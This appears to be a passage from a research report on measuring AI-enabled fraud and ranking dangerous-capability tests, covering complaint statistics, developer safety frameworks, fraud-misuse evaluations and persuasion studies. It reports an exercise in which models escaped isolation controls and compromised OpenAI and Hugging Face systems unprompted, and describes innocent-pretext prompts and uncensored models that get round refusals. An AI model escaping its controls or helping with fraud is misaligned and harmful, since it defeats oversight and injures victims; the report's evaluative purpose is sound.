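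According to the FTC, the number of fraud reports stayed about the same in 2024, but the share of people filing them who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. That change alone would have increased total losses by about 41%. Total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss per victim must have fallen by about 11%.

An average loss can't show whether the number of victims is rising at the top and the bottom at the same time. More victims losing less each looks like mass crime or the middle, but that pattern is compatible with the FTC's statement that a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more has driven most of the growth since 2020.

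The FBI and the FTC also report different trends for the same crime. According to the FTC (2026), reports of people posing as government officials rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of mass text messages about unpaid road tolls. Reported losses rose by only about 17%, from $789 million to $920 million, so the average loss per report fell by about a sixth. In the FBI's figures, complaints about this crime rose by 87% and the average loss rose by 5%. A researcher could therefore find evidence of mass crime in one database and miss it in the other.

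Figures from smaller complaint services differ even more. Reports to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker rose by 80% in 2025 while reported losses fell, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*. This might be a sign of saturation. Phishing reports to another service rose by 85%, according to its *New Report* on the top ten scams of 2025, while the FBI's count hardly changed. Publicity or a simpler reporting form can also raise the number of reports to one service.

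### How much fraud involves AI?

In 2025, the FBI marked 22,364 complaints as related to AI, or 2.2% of the total. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses, or 4.3%. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The average AI-marked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. But investment fraud, where losses are always large, makes up 71% of AI-marked losses and only 41% of all losses. It's fairer to compare complaints about the same crime:

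| Crime | AI-marked complaints | Average loss when AI-marked | Average loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Victims whose cases were marked as involving AI lost more than other victims in two of these crimes and less in the other two. In any case, people who lose a lot may look harder for an explanation and be more likely to mention AI.

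The 4.3% could be too high, because the FBI applies the mark to any complaint that refers to AI. Someone who paid for an "AI trading system" that never existed would probably mention AI, even if a person wrote every message. The FTC has sued several companies over false claims about AI products, including promises that AI would help customers make money.

It could also be far too low, because most victims can't tell whether AI helped write a friendly message. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam compounds there were already using ChatGPT daily. If all these scams involved some AI, they alone would account for $7.2 billion in AI-related losses, or about 35% of all losses in the FBI's report.

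However, victims might have lost most of that $7.2 billion even without AI. If AI let those gangs take 10% more than they otherwise would have, it added about $660 million of harm, which is less than the FBI's $893 million. The FBI's figure could therefore greatly understate criminals' adoption of AI and still overstate the harm AI added.

Scaling the figure up for unreported crime doesn't solve this. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the AI share is still 4.3%. The calculation assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud report it, and recognise the AI, as often as the FBI's figures imply.

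### Asking the public

Surveys can reach victims who never report the scam. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. Of these, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. About 12% of these scams involved AI or a deepfake, according to respondents.

That is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Gallup asked everyone directly about AI, whereas the FBI counts only people who mention it, and Gallup's 12% is a share of scams rather than of money. Gallup's respondents also had to guess whether AI was involved, and the sample is so small that the true share could easily be a few points higher or lower. Gallup has only one year of answers to this question, so its data can't show whether AI scams are growing.

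The survey is more useful for showing which crimes are missing from official data. Victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 3% of scams with losses under $125 and 20% of those with losses of $2,000 or more. Suppose AI causes 10,000 extra scams that cost $100 each and 1,000 that cost $5,000 each. The agencies would receive reports of about 300 of the small scams and 200 of the large ones. The average loss would be about $545, but the average reported loss would be about $2,060. Mass crime could therefore grow a lot and hardly appear in complaint data.

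Surveys measure total losses imprecisely because a few people lose far more than everyone else. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, while the mean was $5,578. Gallup estimates that individuals lost $68 billion in total, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. A survey of the same size probably couldn't detect a 25% increase in losses next year.

Estimates for other regions have the same problem. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime puts 2025 scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The top of that range is 29% higher than the bottom, so a year's growth in losses could be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The estimate suggests that US complaints cover only a small part of scam losses, but it doesn't show how much AI added.

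### Is AI-assisted fraud 4.5 times as profitable?

Interpol says AI-assisted fraud is about 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. The number seems to come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis made the same claim in a blog post in January 2026, two months before Interpol did, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*.

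Chainalysis checked which known scam operations had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, as Investment Executive explains. The operations that had bought them took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* correctly describes this ratio of about 4.5 as a ratio of revenue. Profit would also depend on what each operation spent on staff, laundering and the AI itself, so the operations that bought AI may not have had higher profit margins.

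The daily figures help to explain the gap. Operations linked to AI sellers received 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Tom's Hardware gives daily revenue of $4,838 and $518. Both figures are about nine times higher for the linked operations, so the two groups took almost the same amount per transfer, roughly $138 and $133. The difference looks more like volume uplift than target uplift.

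Those amounts are rough. They are far below the average scam payment of $2,764 that Chainalysis reported for 2025, possibly because the daily figures describe a typical gang and a few very large payments raise the average.

The larger problem is that richer gangs may buy more AI. In an invented example where AI doesn't affect anyone's income, 100 small gangs take $500,000 each and 20 large ones take $5 million each.

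| | Small gangs | Large gangs | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI | 10 | 15 | $3.2 million |
| Didn't buy AI | 90 | 5 | $737,000 |

In this example, the gangs that bought AI take 4.3 times as much as the others, even though the AI had no effect. That is nearly the same gap as in Chainalysis's real figures. Chainalysis compared different operations, although The Next Web describes its figures as showing the same operation reaching more people.

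Chainalysis identified AI users by their payments to AI sellers it recognises, which adds to the problem because a large gang makes more payments and is therefore more likely to be identified. A small gang that pays for ChatGPT by card, or uses it for free, ends up in the comparison group. If AI does help, misclassifying these gangs would understate the gap. Selection and misclassification bias the figure in opposite directions, so the true effect could be well above or below 4.5, although selection alone could explain all of it.

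A better test would follow the same gangs over time. If a gang's revenue rose after its first AI purchase, and rose faster than the revenue of similar gangs that hadn't yet bought AI, AI would be a more likely cause. Blockchains record the date of every payment, so the data may already exist. In testimony for Chainalysis to a US Senate committee, Burns Koven (2026) recommended using blockchain data to measure whether government action against scams works. Researchers could also use it to study the effect of AI purchases.

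### Other reasons for the rise

Fraud was growing quickly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of about 57% a year. They then doubled to $20.9 billion by 2025, an average of about 27% a year. The average yearly increase in dollars grew only a little, from about $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion. Losses did not jump in any obvious way when chatbots arrived. However, the pandemic had pushed much of life online in 2020 and 2021, so growth might have slowed much more afterward without AI.

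Cryptocurrency prices can also change the total. About 54% of the losses in the FBI's 2025 report involved cryptocurrency. If a victim sends coins bought years ago, a 30% rise in their price makes the same theft 30% larger in dollars. The price matters much less when a victim buys $10,000 worth of coins and sends them straight to a scammer. Rising prices may also make promises of quick profits easier to believe, which would increase the number of victims even if scammers didn't use AI.

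Changes in how the FBI sorts complaints create further breaks in the statistics. In 2025, for example, it added a new type for charity fraud. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so romance-baiting can count as either a romance scam or investment fraud. About a quarter of the complaints in 2025 don't appear under any listed type.

Better defences can hide an increase in attempts. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its programme against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. Losses can stay flat even when AI doubles the number of people deceived, as in the earlier example of bank checks, so someone who looked only at losses would conclude that AI had made little difference.

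Official reports sometimes attribute a rise in losses to AI. Interpol says losses from cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million, mainly because of AI-assisted scams, password theft and automated deception. That explanation groups AI with methods criminals used long before it, so it doesn't show how much of the extra $292 million depended on AI. Better reporting can also produce a large percentage increase when reported losses start this low.

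### Data that would separate the predictions

Banks could provide much better figures than federal complaints do. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 55% of scams to a bank or similar institution. In a separate Associated Press-NORC poll, 58% of victims had told their bank or card company and only 15% had told federal law enforcement, according to ASIS International. Banks also know about payments they stopped, so they can count attempts as well as successful thefts.

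The most useful step would be to publish the number of victims by size of loss, separately for each crime. If mass crime is growing, most of the new victims should have lost less than about $500. If crime in the middle, between mass and targeted, is growing, the new victims should be people who lost a few thousand dollars and small companies that lost somewhat more. Growth in targeted crime would add victims with the largest losses. Dividing each loss by the victim's savings or company revenue would be even better, because $50,000 is a small loss for a large company but could be everything a retired person has.

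Investigators would also need to record how much work went into each attack. They could randomly sample a few hundred cases each year and note whether the first message was personalized, how long the conversation lasted and how many other people received the same text. They could check seized phones and chat logs for evidence that the criminals used AI, instead of relying on the victim's guess.

Researchers could estimate how much of the increase in fraud AI caused by comparing languages. Suppose conversational scams rose by 60% among speakers of a language that few scammers knew before chatbots, and by 20% among English speakers in the same country. The extra 40 percentage points would be a rough estimate of what AI translation added, if the two groups use the same banks and report fraud equally often.

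## Which criminal uses do AI developers test for now?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that could make a model severely dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The criminal uses they cover are mainly hacking and making chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no separate threshold for fraud, although scammers were among the first criminals to use AI heavily.

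### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even $200 billion would be 40% of the estimated yearly cost of all cybercrime. AI could therefore add tens of billions of dollars in fraud every year without meeting the definition.

The misuse thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refer to "severe scale" without giving a dollar amount. Google published this edition, version 3.1, in April, and it was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber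 offence and harmful manipulation. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the same four.

| | Cyberattack | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: does this alone, with unknown flaws, across many well-defended systems | No threshold since April 2025 |
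| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Exploratory: can substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for newcomers | Distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Ordinary fraud doesn't reach OpenAI's cyber thresholds, because a scammer who talks someone into sending money hasn't attacked a computer. It could count as manipulation under the other two documents. The Code's description includes deception through long conversations in which people can't tell that someone is influencing them, and romance-baiting fits that well. But the Code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Google's threshold applies only if the extra harm is severe.

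Google has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. So far this tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control. It does not cover cyberattacks or manipulation, though Google says it may add other risks. A model that helped scammers steal an extra $10 billion a year might therefore not reach any of Google's thresholds.

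Anthropic relies less on fixed thresholds than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company once promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the edition that took effect in July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, and includes risk reports and rules for outside reviewers. The 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic made no commitments about persuasion because it considered the subject too poorly understood. Yet Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, so a company can act on a danger without a threshold for it.

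### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI used to track persuasion in its framework, but in April 2025 it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added its manipulation threshold.

The largest change in 2026 concerned hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*.

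This led OpenAI to require stricter isolation for work on Astra and to monitor the model whenever it used tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A finding about fraud would not have led to similar measures.

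OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it described in August are meant to keep powerful models secure and under control while the company trains and tests them, and they don't address fraud.

### Hacking tests

The simplest hacking tests are puzzles in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from around 10% in early 2024. Simulated networks, like the one Mythos Preview got through in three of ten attempts, are harder.

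OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an exercise in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got round the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. This is better evidence of hacking ability than a puzzle score because the systems were real, but it doesn't show whether a criminal could make money from such an attack.

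Human uplift studies such as RAND's compare people with and without a model, so they can show whether AI helps beginners or experts more, which a test of the model alone can't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to map out specific cyberattacks and look for the stages where AI would make a real difference.

### A test of help with fraud

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested how much AI models help fraudsters by asking 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic.

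Each scenario had six stages, from planning the crime to reaching more victims. At each stage, the researchers sent one prompt that stated the criminal purpose openly and another that asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security presentation. A language model then graded every answer for usability from 1 to 6. A refusal scored 1, material ready for immediate use scored 4, and a tool that could do the job with hardly any human direction scored 6.

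Most answers were of little use to a criminal, with about 88.5% scoring 1 or 2 and only 5.6% scoring 4 or more. Innocent pretexts raised the average score by 0.86 points. They made the most difference for identity theft, where the prompts were more technical and models almost always refused openly criminal requests. Models were slightly less strict about openly criminal requests for the other two crimes, which depend more on deceiving people than on technical skill.

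Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning someone had retrained them to stop refusing. They scored 4 or more on 22.5% of answers. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, concludes that the risk depends on a model's safety training rather than its capability. It adds that almost all the most useful answers came from open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) whose safeguards were weakened or missing.

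The paper's numbers don't fit that last claim very well. The uncensored models took only about 6% of the tests, so they produced roughly a quarter of the answers that scored 4 or more. The rest came from models that nobody had deliberately uncensored, though some of those may have had weak safeguards to begin with.

The low scores are also less reassuring than they look. The researchers made only simple attempts to get round refusals and didn't adapt their prompts to the model's answers, whereas a real scammer would rephrase a request that failed. The newest models in the study date from 2025. More importantly, the study measured the help a model gives to a criminal, and never had a model talk to a victim. A model that refuses to plan a romance scam may still write weeks of affectionate messages for one.

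Developers' own reports have less on fraud. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but none on fraud, and it groups its safeguard tests under cybersecurity and weapons only. Anthropic has run simulations in which AI agents helped users commit fraud, but these tested whether an agent goes along with wrongdoing at work, not how much it would help a professional scammer.

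### Persuasion and real money

Persuasion experiments come closer to what a scammer does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes a project that tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people, but it was about political opinions. In June 2026, several of the same researchers released a study that also involved money.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the best could win £1,000. In the first experiment, AI shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did.

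In the last experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and a third group had an unrelated chat. Compared with that third group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

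This is good evidence that AI can persuade strangers by text to give away money. But the participants gave part of a small bonus that researchers had just offered them to a well-known charity, after about ten minutes of conversation. Someone who sends their savings to an unknown investment site has much more to lose and more reason to be suspicious. A scammer also has to get a stranger to reply in the first place, while people who sign up for paid surveys have already agreed to talk.

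Scammers would also have to give up part of the AI's advantage. In the opinion experiments, the AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, which would quickly reveal that it wasn't human. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI that wrote as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6). But an AI that ties with a champion debater and costs pennies would still be useful to a scammer.

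AI's advantage seemed to come mainly from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Making many claims should help more with a fake investment pitch than with building a friendship. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were barely more likely to think their partner was lying when more of its claims were false.

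The study also suggests that AI helps a scammer more by doing the persuading than by teaching the scammer to persuade. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they were only 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

By September 2026, the conversations no longer had a detectable effect on whether people would make a new donation. This fading matters less for fraud than for politics or charity, because a scammer who gets one large payment doesn't need the effect to last, and can keep talking to the victim to get more.

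Google DeepMind's experiments are closer to fraud in another way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether it changed people's attitudes and behaviour, in finance and other areas. Google DeepMind (2026) now builds its manipulation tests on this work. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists economic harm among the outcomes of manipulation, so large-scale investment fraud could fall within what the company looks for, even without a test of that name.

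### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests measure how well a model does a task once. The number of fraud victims also depends on how many people a criminal can contact. Suppose a scammer working alone talks to 100 people in a month and gets money from two of them, while an AI talks to 1,000 and gets money from 15. A test that compared only success rates would rank the AI below the human, at 1.5% against 2%, even though it defrauded more people. To account for scale, evaluators would have to record the cost of each conversation and whether quality falls when the model runs hundreds at once.

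Short tests also reveal little about reliability. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that scares the victim away, and another has a 5% chance. After one day, the first model would have 99 of every 100 victims left and the second would have 95, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. After 30 days, the first would have 74 left and the second 21. A romance-baiting scam can take months, but the donation experiment lasted about ten minutes per person and the UK fraud test used 12 prompts.

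The tests also leave out cash-out. Hacking tests generally end when the model gets in or finds the hidden text. In the donation experiment, the researchers already held the money, so nobody needed a money mule and no bank could stop the payment. A model might do very well on all these tests and still add little harm if criminals can't move more money.

### Usage policies, monitoring and bans

OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track help explain why fraud isn't one of them. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what was possible before, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Fraud is clearly plausible, but it is an old crime that grows through many separate thefts, some of which banks can stop. There is usually time to notice a rise in fraud and respond, which isn't true of a biological attack.

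A company that runs a model on its own computers can also cut off people who misuse it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High cyber threshold vague but describes cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the company could then withdraw the model. Google lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among its possible safeguards.

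Monitoring linked accounts together can reveal a scam that a filter checking one friendly message at a time may miss, as the three moderation tools in Gressel's study did. When OpenAI traced a scam operation to Cambodia in July 2026, it could look across a group of accounts, where job adverts and records of workers' debts made the crime much easier to recognise. But the gang was already contacting victims by then. Reports on such cases also describe only what a company has caught, so they can't show what share of scammers it misses.

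A ban costs criminals money even if they return with a new account. Dupont and colleagues found a seller asking $80 for a replacement account. If the AI company closes that account after 100 conversations, the ban adds 80 cents to the cost of each conversation, as much as the captive worker cost in the earlier example. If the company closes it only after 10,000 conversations, the ban adds less than a cent. Monitoring can therefore make fraud much less profitable, but only if it leads to accounts being closed quickly.

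None of this works on open-weight models. A criminal who runs one at home has no account to lose, and the developer can't see the conversations. In the UK fraud test, the model with the highest predicted score for usable answers was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Criminals do get lower-quality work from weaker models. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware and got fewer than half as many clicks as a human expert. That gap should shrink as open-weight models improve.

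Open-weight models can also weaken the case for safeguards on other models. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a threshold even if rival models are just as dangerous. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a similar model with few safeguards is already available, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. That reasoning is sensible for any one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful release could lower the standard for everyone else.

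## How should dangerous-capability tests be ranked?

Developers can't test each new model for every crime, because realistic tests are expensive and need scarce experts. They now test mostly for hacking and weapons. Whether fraud should get higher priority depends on how much AI could increase the harm from each crime, and on what developers would do differently after seeing the results.

### How much crime is there to add to?

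Lukosiute and colleagues reached their estimate of $500 billion a year by adding about $200 billion that individuals lose, $200 billion that attacks cost businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion that organisations spend on prevention.

For individuals, they started with a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 each in a year to six types of cybercrime. They adjusted this for inflation and for crimes missing from the survey, multiplied it by the number of US adults, and scaled the result up to the world in proportion to the size of economies.

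The estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for missing crimes, which assumes that the six types make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, their share of FBI complaints in 2019. By 2024 their share had fallen to 14%, and using that figure would raise the estimate from about $200 billion to about $440 billion. Both figures are shares of complaints rather than of money lost. The six types also leave out investment fraud, which now causes the largest losses in the FBI's figures.

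The estimate for businesses is based on a British government survey that asked firms about their most disruptive attack of the year. It multiplies the cost of that attack by three to cover all of a firm's attacks, and the multiplier is a guess. Fewer than 80 large companies gave cost data, so one very large victim could change the average a lot. The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, the distress of victims and the suffering of trafficked workers.

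The table shows how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add a given amount of harm, at the central estimate and at both ends of the 90% confidence interval.

| Harm added per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

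The 20% in the middle column holds only if spending on prevention rises too. If only losses rise, they have to grow by 25% to add $100 billion. Criminals could still cause an increase of that size just by committing familiar crimes more efficiently.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could see such increases directly in the data. Their confidence interval is $900 billion wide, nine times the largest increase in the table. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a quarter in 2025 alone, for many possible reasons, so a 2% rise due to AI would not be noticeable. A developer that waits for crime statistics to show harm from its models could wait for years.

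### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the increase itself. They chose nine types of attack, ranging from an amateur's invoice fraud to a state's theft of missile designs. For each type, they estimated their four factors, including the number of attackers and the damage per successful attack, in a world without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking tasks.

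Each estimate included a best guess and a range. A computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them together to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Nine human experts provided the estimates for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases. The largest percentage increase was in amateur phishing. In this scenario, one person with a budget of up to $1,000 gets into the email of a small firm or regional bank and changes the payment details on a real invoice. This is more like the crimes that fall between mass and targeted ones than like bulk spam.

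The ransomware results also fit the argument about the middle. AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies and the number of successful attacks on them, but made little difference for large companies. The pattern was less clear for electricity companies, where better AI drew more attackers to the large ones.

Expected losses appeared to fall in two cases, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. One reason is that Claude predicted AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. The other is the way Claude filled in the ranges, because leaving out unlikely but very large losses lowers the average. Suppose a researcher thinks an attack probably costs $1 million but sees a one-in-ten chance that it costs $50 million. The average is $5.9 million. If Claude raises the likely figure to $1.2 million and leaves out the unlikely one, the average falls by 80%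 even though the likely damage rose. The apparent falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

Claude also estimated much smaller increases in total losses than human experts did in the one case that both estimated. The experts' increases were in places more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other eight attacks, the models understate the increases, possibly by different amounts, which would change the order of the attacks.

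Another weakness of the phishing finding is that the researchers had no suitable test of deceiving people, so they tied all their estimates to two sets of hacking tasks. They had to use a model's ability to break into software to guess how much better it would be at tricking an accountant.

The hacking scores are also out of date. They come from a time when the best models solved about 55% of the tasks in one set and 12.5% in the other. The UK AI Security Institute tracks how long the hacking tasks that models can finish would take a person. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that rate, it would have grown almost eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the trend. Murray and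 colleagues also modelled an AI that solves every task in both sets and found much higher losses, which are probably a better guide to today's models.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment a starting point* suggested skipping most of this work, guessing that experts would do better if someone simply described the new model to them and asked how much harm it would cause in a year. That might well be more accurate, since small errors in a chain of estimates multiply. But if two experts then answered $1 billion and $20 billion, nobody would know why they disagreed. With separate estimates, they might find that they disagree only about how many amateurs would try the crime, which researchers could then study.

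### Testing the steps that cost the most

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks at which parts of an attack take the most time and skill. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, argue that complex attacks have been rare partly because they require so much of both, and that the main danger is AI making the hardest parts quick and easy.

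The researchers propose to track this the way statisticians track inflation, by recording the price of a basket of ordinary goods. Evaluators would record the cost of a "basket" of ordinary attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that use previously unknown flaws.

Ten security specialists at Google estimated the resources a typical colleague would need to repeat 13 well-known attacks without AI. They divided each attack into phases and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the resources. Building the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and used an average of 36% of the resources. Studying the target was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Installing the software on the victim's computers averaged only 3%.

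Given these shares, the same budget would pay for about 56% more attacks if AI made tool-building free, but only 3% more if it made installation free. A developer with time for one test should therefore test whether the model can build the tools.

The cost estimates are less useful for ordinary crime. The researchers picked the 13 attacks for the enormous damage they did or could have done, and several were the work of states. They also valued labour at $500,000 a year, far more than most criminals could hope to earn. None of the 13 was a romance-baiting or investment scam, where the main costs are talking to victims and moving money. A basket would work just as well for those crimes, but someone would have to collect the prices.

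### More fraud or one enormous attack?

Fraud does its damage in many small thefts, while a single attack on widely used software could cost billions of dollars in a few days. One way to compare them is by expected harm, the cost of an event multiplied by its chance of happening. Suppose AI adds 5% to the $200 billion that individuals lose each year, or $10 billion. One very large attack adds the same expected harm when

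extra chance per year × cost of the attack = $10 billion

A $100 billion attack would therefore have to become 10 percentage points more likely each year. The table gives the result for other attack sizes and for a smaller rise in individual losses.

| Cost of the attack | Extra yearly chance that equals 5% more individual losses | Extra yearly chance that equals 1% more |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 20% |
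| $100 billion | 10% | 2% |
| $500 billion | 2% | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 0.2% |

We can compare the first row with WannaCry, a worm that locked files around the world in 2017. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. High estimates put the damage at about $10 billion. AI would have to cause an extra attack of that size every year to do as much harm as a 5% rise in individual losses.

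Estimates of the chance of something ten times worse are very rough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated a more than 10% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, taken together, would cause a catastrophe within five years, which could mean losses above $100 billion or more than a million deaths.

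A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If the catastrophe costs $100 billion, the expected harm is about $2 billion a year, about the same as a 1% rise in individual losses. It could cost far more, but the experts' estimate also covered biological weapons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance, so they may have counted some of the same disasters several times.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 report by Halstead and Righetti, looks at one kind of attack in more detail. WannaCry needed a rare type of exploit that takes over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI made the ability to develop such exploits widely available. In that scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in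 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

If expected damage reached $20 billion, for example, AI would have added $10 billion to $16 billion of it, at least as much as the 5% rise in individual losses. That assumes the ability becomes widely available. If the chance of that is one in four, the expected added harm drops to between $2.5 billion and $4 billion.

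With these numbers, a ranking by expected harm would put fraud first and worms second. But nobody has measured what percentage AI adds to individual losses, and if it is only 1%, or $2 billion, worms come first.

Counting only dollars also leaves out much of the harm. Some fraud victims lose everything they have, and a worm that shuts down hospitals can kill people. These are reasons to give both fraud and worms more weight.

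### The case for starting with the worst

A certain loss of $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm. Many people would rather prevent the second, with good reason. Society can adapt to a steady loss, because banks tighten their checks and police learn how criminal gangs operate. A worm that hits a million companies in one day leaves no time to adapt, and there aren't enough specialists to repair everything at once.

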